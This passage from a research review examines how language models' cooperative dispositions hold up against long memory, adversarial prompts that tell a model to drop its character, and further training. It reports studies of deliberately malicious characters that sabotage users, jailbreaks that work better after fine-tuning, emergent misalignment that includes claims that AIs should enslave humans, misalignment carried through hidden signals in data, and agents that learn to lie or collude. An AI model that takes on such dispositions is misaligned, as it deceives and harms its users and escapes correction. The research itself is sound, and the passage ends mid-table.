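| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 60.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 20.0% | 5.2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost every time at every length from one round to 80, so the effect depends heavily on the game. The paper's main claim is that longer memory damaged cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. But those 18 are all the combinations that didn't stay at 95% or above, including some in which the model cooperated little to begin with. One is Mistral-7B in the trust game, where the cooperation rate fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

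To separate the effects of context length and content, the researchers kept 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so a long context alone did not cause the decline.

The paper treats this as a weakness in the models' reasoning, but a stable reciprocal disposition could produce the same result, since it also responds to the partner's record. The persistence of the distrust looks less healthy. When the researchers paired a Llama-4-Scout copy that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less. A short memory lets a player forgive, but it would presumably also help an exploiter, because the player would soon stop seeing the betrayals.

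Reasoning before answering reduced cooperation in some games. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. That was the model's worst game, and GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed with or without reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference in Affonso's ten-round games, which suggests that short games can miss its effect. A longer record gives a model more defections to list before it decides.

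As the visible history grew, the models' written reasoning mentioned cooperation and the long term less often, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term consequences, taken only from the public goods game. They chose examples based on the reasoning, not the final move, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation.

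The results include untrained comparisons at every memory length, so retention can be calculated from the gains in cooperation that the training produced.

| Game | Gain with 2 rounds visible | Gain with 80 rounds visible | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.1 points | 14.7 points | 474% |
| Public goods game | 25.0 | 49.6 | 198% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 45.8 | 79.3 | 173% |
| Trust game | 54.3 | 65.2 | 120% |

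Retention is above 100% because the untrained model got worse with a longer memory and the trained one didn't. The figure for the prisoner's dilemma is inflated, since the untrained model already cooperated 96.9% of the time with two rounds visible. In the traveler's dilemma, some runs at intermediate lengths still collapsed. The trained copies played only one another, so they never faced an exploiter.

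No matching figure exists for an instruction. The closest evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-8B a reminder about total score, but their games lasted only 30 rounds and they did not vary the model's memory. Testing Mistral-7B with the same reminder in its prompt, first with two rounds visible and then with 80, would provide the missing numbers.

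## Which holds better against adversarial prompts, an instruction or training?

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared how well instructions and training hold when a user tells a model to drop its character. They gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) the same 11 characters in four ways: by system prompt, activation steering, partial training and full training. Then they asked each version to stop playing the character.

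Most of the characters are defined by a way of talking, such as sarcastic, poetic or mathematical. Three are more about values: a "loving" assistant that cares about all living beings, a "flourishing" one that puts humanity's interests first, and a "misaligned" one that sabotages users while seeming to help them.

### How the character training works

The researchers first write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements about how the assistant behaves and what it values.

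The second step is preference optimization. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training then makes the small model more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own. Because the constitution is never in its prompt, the small model has to learn to behave this way by default.

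In the third step, the partly trained model writes further training material about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, producing biographies, diary entries and letters to an earlier version of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tune it on all 12,000 texts, which are meant to fill in details that ten statements leave out. For example, one Llama model with the nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

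### Asking a model to drop its character

For the main test, every version answered 500 ordinary prompts, then answered them again with each of eight instructions added. Some instructions told the model to stop role-playing and answer as its real self, while others asked for a neutral tone or the manner of a standard assistant. A classifier (a small language model trained on answers written without the added instructions) then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. A correct prediction meant that the character still showed in the answer.

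System prompts broke down easily, and the added instruction often brought back the ordinary assistant's voice. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the researchers had to tune its strength by hand for each model. Training worked best on average, and full training did better than partial training.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual voice, and a trained version then continued the conversation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing among 11 characters would score about 0.09.

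| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial (first two steps) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full (all three steps) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This test compared two amounts of training. It included no prompted or steered models, so it doesn't measure how well instructions hold up. The third step also added about 8 million tokens of training text to the 6 million in the second, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training, regardless of what the texts were about.

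### A firmer character or just a new default?

Several of the eight instructions ask the model to behave naturally. A prompted model follows these instructions by dropping the character and returning to the ordinary assistant, whereas a trained model can follow them without changing, because the character is its default behavior. The instructions that ask for a neutral tone are a fairer test of resistance, but the published results average all eight.

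The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they were small models from 2024 and 2025, and their system prompt described the character without telling them to keep it up if a user objected. A model trained to rank its instructions, like the GPT-5-Mini of Guo and colleagues, might have kept the character better. Telling a model to keep its character may not be enough. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) used a system prompt that told models to keep their persona even against a malicious user, and its attack still changed the personas that eight models showed on questionnaires.

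The classifier measures how a model speaks rather than what it decides, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in cooperation. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions all refused, each in its own voice. The classifier could tell these answers apart even though the models had all made the same decision. A "loving" model that spoke tenderly to its partner and then defected would still be classified as in character.

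The classifier also had no category for the ordinary assistant. It had to assign an answer in that voice to one of the 11 characters, perhaps a milder one, and the answer could then count as a success for that character. The attacks were eight fixed phrases, whereas a determined user would change tactics after the first refusal.

### Why later text can displace an instruction

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, offer an explanation of why prompts are fragile. A language model has to infer from its context what kind of text it is continuing, and anyone who adds to the context can shift that inference. Their example is a model deciding whether it is reading Wikipedia or Reddit. Applied to a cooperative character, the idea looks like this:

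chance of cooperating = P(kind character) × P(cooperates if kind) + P(selfish character) × P(cooperates if selfish)

Suppose a model can play a kind character, which cooperates 95% of the time, or a selfish one, which cooperates 10% of the time. If the system prompt makes the kind character 90% likely, the model cooperates 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 86.5% of the time. If an attacker's text lowers that 90% to 40%, the rate falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 44%. The attack changes which character the context suggests, but not how either character behaves. This fits the shift that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues saw inside Qwen when a prompt gave it a criminal role.

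To fix this, Castillo and colleagues supply that information through a separate input. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Mancelle-3B, in which one network reads a list of features describing the upcoming passage and a second network writes the text. The second can read from the first but can't write to it, so nothing in the conversation can alter the list. Under adversarial prompts, steering through the separate input kept 88% to 92% of its effect, compared with 19% to 26% for steering by ordinary prompt.

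These figures measure retention more closely than the classifier scores do, but they concern the content of text, not choices that require the model to give anything up. The method also requires pretraining a new model. It is still an instruction in the sense that an operator can change it at any time, and it holds because the model learned from the start to depend on it.

### Do personas change behavior or only self-description?

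Some persona prompts change how a model describes itself but have little effect on its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models prompts describing either an agreeable person or a self-disciplined one. The models' answers to personality questionnaires moved strongly in the expected direction. But the agreeable prompt had a weak and inconsistent effect on whether models changed their answers to moral dilemmas when a user disagreed, and the self-disciplined prompt had no reliable effect on how much risk models took in a card game.

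This seems to conflict with the experiments by Sakai and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated when their prompt set agreeableness to the minimum. The results probably differ because a personality description affects a choice more when it closely matches that choice. Calling a model "cooperative and trusting" nearly tells it which move to make in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas an agreeable person has no particular reason to change their mind about a moral dilemma. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behavior above 0.20.

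They therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in a specific task, then tested them on that task in the same conversation or in a new one. These are the correlations between what the models said and what they did:

| Task | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about their own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
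| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

In the same conversation, a model's self-description remains in its context, so its behavior may be adjusted to match. The link between self-descriptions and giving in to users disappeared in a new conversation because the behavior changed while the self-descriptions stayed fairly steady. Persona prompts made the self-descriptions even steadier but didn't restore the link in any model that had lost it.

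A model's promise to cooperate is poor evidence about how it will play in a fresh conversation. Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires for a similar reason. They let each model choose one of two traits to adopt, without naming it, and had another model infer the choice from its answer. Training on the loving character raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it still only measures how the models choose to talk.

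### Tests on larger models

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black used the same character training on Qwen 3 8B and on Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times the size of the largest model in the original experiments. Their 15 characters were historical figures and types, such as Charles Darwin, who held beliefs now known to be false. The researchers inserted one of these beliefs as the model's own statement, then objected that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief.

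| Model and training | Defended the belief | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain fine-tuning | 14% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, character training | 62% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B, plain fine-tuning | 17% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 8B, character training | 42% | 54% |

After plain fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character, Llama took on the character's identity in 98% of answers to questions about who it was. Yet it usually gave up the character's beliefs at the first objection, often while still speaking in the character's voice, so a test of voice alone would have missed the change. Prompted models defended the beliefs even less often.

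Training is therefore too broad a category to compare with prompting, since light training can be nearly as shallow. The trained models were also given the persona prompt during the test, so the 62% reflects the combined effect of the prompt and the training.

Choices about risk are closer to cooperation, because the model has to pass up a possible gain. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote constitutions for a moderately cautious agent and gave them to four Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, either in a prompt or through training. The constitutions set an exact degree of caution:

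utility of x dollars = −e^(−0.01x)

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. The sure amount with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The agent should therefore prefer a sure $40 to the flip but prefer the flip to a sure $5.

All four models followed the prompt easily. On the standard questions, training worked nearly as well as the prompt in the Gemma models but much less well in the Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the format, for example by having the model act through a software tool or by describing probabilities in words, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, more often than the same models with the constitution in their prompt. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question where the gamble was only slightly better.

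Dhoot and colleagues did not try to talk the models out of their caution, so their experiment shows that training can change real choices, but it does not show whether the change withstands adversarial prompts. They also found that training on statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better in all four models than training on procedures such as "whenever this happens, I do that". If the same is true of cooperation, general kindness may be easier to train this way than reciprocity, which is a conditional rule.

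Prompts can also add to the effect of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained 27-billion-parameter Gemma models on 190 million tokens of documents in line with a charter of rules, then tried various reminders in the prompt. Only a full description of the charter made a significant difference, while telling the models to follow it by name did not.

Two results involve hostile prompts and models of more than 10 billion parameters. Singh found that Gemma-2-27B resisted amoral characters after moral training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that character training made GPT-OSS-20B answer fewer disguised harmful requests, although later training that rewarded such answers largely undid the effect. Neither study compared the trained model with one given the same values in its prompt.

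### Durable bad characters

Open Character Training can instill a malicious character as readily as a kind one. The constitution for the "misaligned" assistant calls for advice that sounds plausible but causes trouble. After this training, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably in part because the model was following its constitution. The robustness averages include this character, so some of the measured robustness may come from a model that stayed malicious after a user asked for a helpful and harmless assistant.

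Fine-tuning a model on malicious characters can also weaken its defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with the same jailbreaks before and after this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions were far more likely to produce harmful output that somebody could act on.

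Such a character can also arise unintentionally. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly malicious after training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues inserted false statements into the replies of a Llama 3.3 70B model with emergent misalignment. When challenged, the model defended 56% of them, close to the 62% after deliberate character training. It defended only 35% of true statements.

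## Can a decision wrapper hold a disposition steadier than a prompt?

A user talks a model out of its character by adding text to its context. A decision wrapper can keep some of that text from reaching the model when it decides, because the wrapper's code controls what the model reads at each step. Oesterheld and colleagues compared a wrapper, a prompt and fine-tuning as ways to give language models the same surrogate goal.

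A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats target something whose loss is harmless. An agent with such a goal isn't fully cooperative, because it gives up nothing for the other side. But a surrogate goal works as a conditional rule, like tit-for-tat, so the comparison shows how accurately each method makes a model follow such a rule and how often the model follows it when it shouldn't.

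### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent handle negotiations. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop unless the owner leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, the rival may waste $100 just to damage the shop.

The owner can reduce this risk by making the agent care just as much about the rival burning $100 in banknotes. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to itself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

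In this invented example, the agent gives in 60% of the time, the rival carries out every threat that the agent refuses, and the advertisements would cost the owner $500 in lost trade:

| Threat | Agent gives in | Rival's average spending | Owner's average loss from carried-out threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 on advertisements | 60% | $40 | $200 |
| Burn $100 | 60% | $40 | $0 |

A surrogate goal only removes the damage from threats that fail. It doesn't stop extortion, because the owner still gives in as often as before. A policy of never giving in would protect the owner more, but it would take away the rival's chance of success, so the rival would have a reason to fight it.

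According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls the added goal a "honeypot". Adding a surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni argues that such changes are unusually robust because the two sides don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be.

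The agent has to give in to both threats at the same rate. If it gave in less often when the rival threatened to burn money, the rival would go back to advertisements. If it gave in more often, the rival would have a reason to make more threats.

Even with equal rates, the rival has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. DiGiovanni suggests adding a small bonus, so that the agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to an advertising campaign costing, say, $110. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version without a bonus, partly because they thought an exact match would be harder to achieve.

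### Detect, translate, respond

The wrapper calls the model up to three times, each time in a new context:

1. **Detect.** The model reads the message and decides whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money.
2. **Translate.** If so, the model rewrites the message so that the threatener spends the same amount on an ordinary threat, and copies everything else word for word.
3. **Respond.** The model reads the rewritten message and decides whether to give in. If detection found no threat to burn money, it reads the original message instead.

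The response step contains no mention of surrogate goals or burning money. In a single context, the model would know that the threat was harmless, so it might refuse more often. An explanation of surrogate goals might also make its answer read more like a game theory text. With separate contexts, if detection and translation were perfect, the model would receive the same request that an ordinary threat would have produced, so it would give in at the same rate.

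Mistakes in detection bring the rate down. Suppose a model normally gives in to a certain threat 60% of the time, but would give in to the money-burning version only 10% of the time without the surrogate goal. If detection misses 5% of cases and translation is perfect, the system gives in at this rate:

0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575

The target is 0.6, so the error is 0.025 and the squared error is 0.000625.

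This calculation assumes that detection has the same 5% chance of failing in every scenario. If it instead always failed in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the squared error would be 0.25 in each failed scenario and 0.0125 on average, 20 times as high. A wrapper that always fails in the same scenarios therefore does much worse on this measure than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

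Under the plain prompt, the model had to treat burning $1,000 exactly like spending $1,000 on harming the user. To do this, the model has to work out how it would have reacted to a threat nobody made, while knowing the actual threat is harmless. The prompt contained an explanation of the idea and about 20 short messages, labeled to show where the rule applied. It didn't include examples of correct decisions, because the correct rate of giving in depends on each model's default behavior.

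To fine-tune GPT-3.5, Oesterheld and colleagues recorded its reasoning and decisions in response to ordinary threats, then trained it to give the same answers to the matching threats to burn money. This worked surprisingly well, although the answers never mentioned burning money and so didn't quite fit the messages. Training on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, worked less well, even after the researchers discarded some answers to match GPT-3.5's rate of giving in.

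### How closely each method matched the target

GPT-4 drafted the 101 test scenarios, and people reviewed and corrected them. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the money-burning threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

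By default, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers first added instructions and examples about when to give in, so every method had to reproduce a partly instructed disposition rather than the models' default one.

Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate of a rate. A model that gave in to both threats exactly 60% of the time would still show an average squared difference of 0.024 from chance alone, almost 40 times the wrapper's error in the example above. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the chance variation:

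estimated squared error = (a − b)² − s²ₐ/20 − s²ᵦ/20

Here a and b are the observed rates of giving in to the two threats, and s²ₐ and s²ᵦ are the variances of the two sets of answers. The estimate can fall below zero when the true error is very small.

| Test | Plain prompt | Fine-tuning | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to money-burning threats at the target rate | Much worse than the others | Closest match | Close second |
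| Responds to ordinary threats as before | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Doesn't give in more to pointless threats | Varies by model | Generally good | Good |
| Average change in decisions without a threat | Just over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | About 1% to 5% |
| Scores on tests of ability | Large drop in some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Both fine-tuning and the wrapper clearly beat the prompt, but the evidence doesn't settle which of the two is more accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that the wrapper produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The better evidence for the wrapper comes from other models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Fine-tuning was also tested on only 32 scenarios, because the other 69 were used for training.

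The refusals may have come from safety training, since the translation step requires a model to write a realistic threat against someone. An experimenter can set aside the 46 scenarios without a result, but a deployed agent still has to respond to them. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which GPT-3.5 learned the translation step from 71 pairs of threats. Like the ordinary wrapper, the hybrid did better than the plain prompt.

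The experiment also can't show how much of the wrapper's advantage comes from separate contexts. Unlike the plain prompt, the wrapper breaks the task into steps and hides the earlier steps from the final decision. A prompt that told the model to detect, translate and respond within one answer would distinguish the two effects. Oesterheld and colleagues considered such a prompt but chose a simpler one for comparison. The argument for separate contexts is convincing, but they didn't test the effect of separating contexts on its own.

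### Side effects

An agent that cares about burning money could start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns them. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn, by accident or on purpose, but nobody makes a threat, and compared the models' decisions with and without the surrogate goal.

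The wrapper changed these decisions least. When detection correctly finds no threat, the model gets only the original question, so the surrogate goal can affect the answer only through a false alarm. The plain prompt stays in the context for every question, including those where it doesn't apply.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect, at about 9%, but this is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it appears. The fine-tuned models also had the plain prompt in their context, which could account for part of the change. All their training examples contained threats, so they were never trained to keep their behavior unchanged in other situations. Adding ordinary money-burning scenarios to the training data would be an obvious improvement. The percentages are also square roots of average squared changes, so 9% could mean a shift of nine percentage points in every scenario, or 30 points in 9% of them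 and none in the rest.

The prompt's other side effects depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on tests of ability, apparently because it refused more often. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and goals. A developer who checked only one of these models, or only one kind of test, could easily miss the problem.

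### Accuracy under pressure

None of these results measures retention, because Oesterheld and colleagues never compared the methods with and without added pressure. Their scenarios included settings for an aggressive or subtle tone, and one in which the threatener argued that the target should care about burned money, but the published results use none of these settings. Comparing the three methods with and without that argument would be an easy first test of whether an argument can make each system adopt or abandon its rule.

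One experiment tested whether fine-tuning carries over to somewhat different threats. It trained a version of GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios in which carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral, such as spreading false rumors, then tested it on 32 in which the threat had no such moral cost. The paper's discussion says the fine-tuned models generally did well as a group, but it includes no separate conclusion about this test. The test scenarios also differed only modestly from the training ones, since every surrogate threat still involved burning money and the model still had to choose between giving in and refusing.

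The models are also old, since Oesterheld and colleagues did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models may well follow an unusual instruction more accurately, which would narrow the prompt's disadvantage. Better models should also make fewer mistakes in detection and translation, which would improve the wrapper.

An opponent who tried to fool the wrapper would be a harder test. A threatener has no reason to hide a threat to burn money, because the agent would probably ignore an undetected threat. It would gain instead by making the threat look more costly to carry out than it is, for example by threatening to burn money it doesn't have. In a social dilemma, a defector does gain from hiding its defection if a tit-for-tat wrapper mistakes it for cooperation.

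Separate contexts offer only partial protection against persuasion. The detection prompt includes an instruction to disregard other instructions in the message, but the translation step copies everything except the threat, so any other argument reaches the response step. A persuasive opponent can't make the model abandon a surrogate goal at that step, because the model no longer sees one. The opponent could still change the model's ordinary response, so the final decision is about as persuadable as the model itself.

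Repeated decisions add the problem that Willis and colleagues saw in their matches with random errors, where mistakes set off reprisals. Suppose two tit-for-tat wrappers start by cooperating, and each misreads the other's last move 5% of the time, in either direction. The chance that a player cooperates in round n is then:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^(n − 1)

The cooperation rate is then 95% in round two and about 69% in round ten, and it eventually approaches 50%. The same 5% error that barely affected a single response to a threat would eventually destroy much of the cooperation between the wrappers.

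### Why the other side has to believe it

A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that burning money will be as effective as buying advertisements. The rival can't easily check this from the agent's behavior. An agent that should give in 60% of the time will often refuse, so one refusal doesn't show whether the surrogate goal is in place. Publishing the wrapper's code would help, but the rival would also need to know which model it calls and that the owner hadn't changed it.

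Another difficulty, which Baumann raises in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the other finds each threat. The test scenarios avoided this by giving both threats the same cost.

An owner who knows that failed threats are harmless could also bargain differently. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, where insurance makes people less careful. The wrapper guards against it in the response step, where the model decides as if the advertisements were real. But it can't stop an owner from telling the agent to bargain harder in general. If rivals expect this, they may refuse to switch to harmless threats.

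*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that are easier to check because anyone watching the game can detect a breach. In one kind, the players agree on how each pair of announced moves will translate into real actions, then play a "token game" by announcing their moves.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply this to a version of Chicken in which two players lose 9 points each if both dare. Their agreement moves every relevant payoff halfway towards 5:

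new payoff = 0.5 × old payoff + 2.5

If both players announce "dare", they now lose only 2 points each. The payoffs keep their order, so the players have the same reasons for choosing each move as before. The agreement resembles the wrapper's translation step, except that both players accept it in advance and may have to pay each other to carry it out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the method on randomly generated games, not on language models.

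### Other wrappers in social dilemmas

Breaking a decision into steps doesn't by itself make a model cooperative. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) describes a workflow for the prisoner's dilemma in which a model considers its own possible moves and its opponent's likely responses. The aim is to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing moves alone. When the game is played once, the equilibrium is mutual defection, and the workflow treats agreements to cooperate as something an opponent could exploit.

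van Duijn and colleagues describe a simpler method, Social Chain-of-Thought, in which the model predicts its opponent's move before choosing its own. A prediction could help a model that wants to reciprocate, but it could equally help a selfish one.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) points to Cicero as a more successful case. This 2022 system combined a language model with a planning program to play the board game Diplomacy, and the paper cites it as evidence that added structure can sustain cooperation even in an adversarial game. But Cicero's language model had also learned from human games, so its success doesn't show how much the planning program contributed.

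The closest comparison between a prompt and outside code in a repeated game comes from a market in which cooperation does harm. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two model-run firms decide each round how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each specializing in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) under three conditions, with 90 runs each:

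| Condition | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and fines by program code | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had almost no effect on average, but two Grok-4 Fast firms colluded less with it (2.40 instead of 3.20) and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more (3.60 instead of 2.93). The program reduced collusion in all six pairings of models.

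The program works through incentives. It compares each firm's output with fixed thresholds, then issues warnings, fines and, rarely, suspensions. For a selfish firm, this should be enough if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding brings an extra $1,000 a round and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to be at least $2,000.

The program imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms evidently kept testing the limits. It changed the game the firms were playing, since it didn't rewrite their decisions. The contracts and mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested also change the game.

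The comparison also gave the program two advantages. Its thresholds covered specialization and market concentration, the same measures that determined the collusion rating. Its firms also received a new notice each round with their current status and advice on recovering from penalties, whereas the ban was one fixed text. Some of the improvement might come from better prompting, since specific corrections helped much more than general reminders in the persona drift experiments. A third group with the same notices but no fines would show how much.

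## What undoes a disposition learned in training?

Trained dispositions held up better than instructed ones in several of the comparisons so far, but most of those tests did not change the model's weights. Developers and customers often train a model again after it has learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues largely removed a selfish strategy from a small model with further training, and a cooperative strategy may be no harder to remove.

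### Training for reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce greedy agents without anyone intending it. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, rewarding each player for its own points and leaving out the Advantage Alignment term. Every model ended at the greedy level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all started above that level and drifted down. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly rose above it and then fell sharply, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play.

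In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, even items worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. They probably stayed honest because their partner was going to claim everything too, so lying would have gained them nothing. Against GPT-OSS-120B, which did adjust its claims to what it was told, the same kind of training taught agents to lie about which hand wins.

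Repetition should give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, but only if its partner punishes reliably. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection against a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the defector then returns to cooperating and the partner punishes it, the defector loses 3 points in the next round. The training counted next-round points at 90%, so that loss is worth 2.7. Defecting is a bad deal only if:

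chance of punishment × 2.7 > 2

The partner therefore has to punish more than 74% of defections. Tit-for-tat does, but Llama-3.1-8B did not when Jung and colleagues tested it. A model that trains against copies that retaliate too rarely will get more reward by defecting. The fixed length of the games doesn't seem to matter, because Piche and colleagues got the same results when the length was random.

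The experiment is better evidence of where this kind of training leads, though, than of how much cooperation there was to lose. Two players choosing at random would average 2.25 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, well above the greedy score of 1, so the starting scores are weak evidence that training destroyed a real disposition. The models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters.

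Rewarding the group's success doesn't guarantee a steady disposition either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on a collective reward and tested on games that weren't part of its training. In a public goods game, its average contribution peaked at 81% of its endowment at training step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered only to 50–53% by steps 186 to 200. When the game let players punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout. Stopping training at step 150 instead of step 100 would therefore have produced a much less cooperative model, but a test that included punishment would not have revealed the difference.

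Training unrelated to games can also weaken cooperation. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues showed their models either the last two rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points in the fully trained models. Most of the extra decline had therefore appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers.

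### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model broadly malicious, as in the emergent misalignment that Sturgeon and colleagues studied. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without warning of them (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

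Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code apparently didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code. An assistant that secretly gives its user flawed code is acting maliciously, and the model may learn to be that kind of assistant in general.

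The result of the second comparison depends on how the test questions are framed. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on the requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions had a classroom framing like the one in the training data. The rate was close to zero with the ordinary questions.

Training data can be harmful without looking harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned GPT-4.1 model write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. A company that trains its agent on another model's output could therefore give the agent a bad disposition that no one would notice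 by reading the data.

None of these experiments measured cooperation in a social dilemma. Betley and colleagues came closest with a benchmark of ethical violations in social decisions, on which the insecure-code models differed markedly from the controls. Researchers could easily have the models play a public goods game before and after the same fine-tuning.

### Can more training repair the damage?

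Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 and then tried to restore them. They fine-tuned some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. To restore the models, they used the same trivia questions with correct answers, or coding tasks with secure code. The table shows scores averaged over the three sizes, where 0 is harmless.

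| Measure | Original | After bad examples | After good examples |
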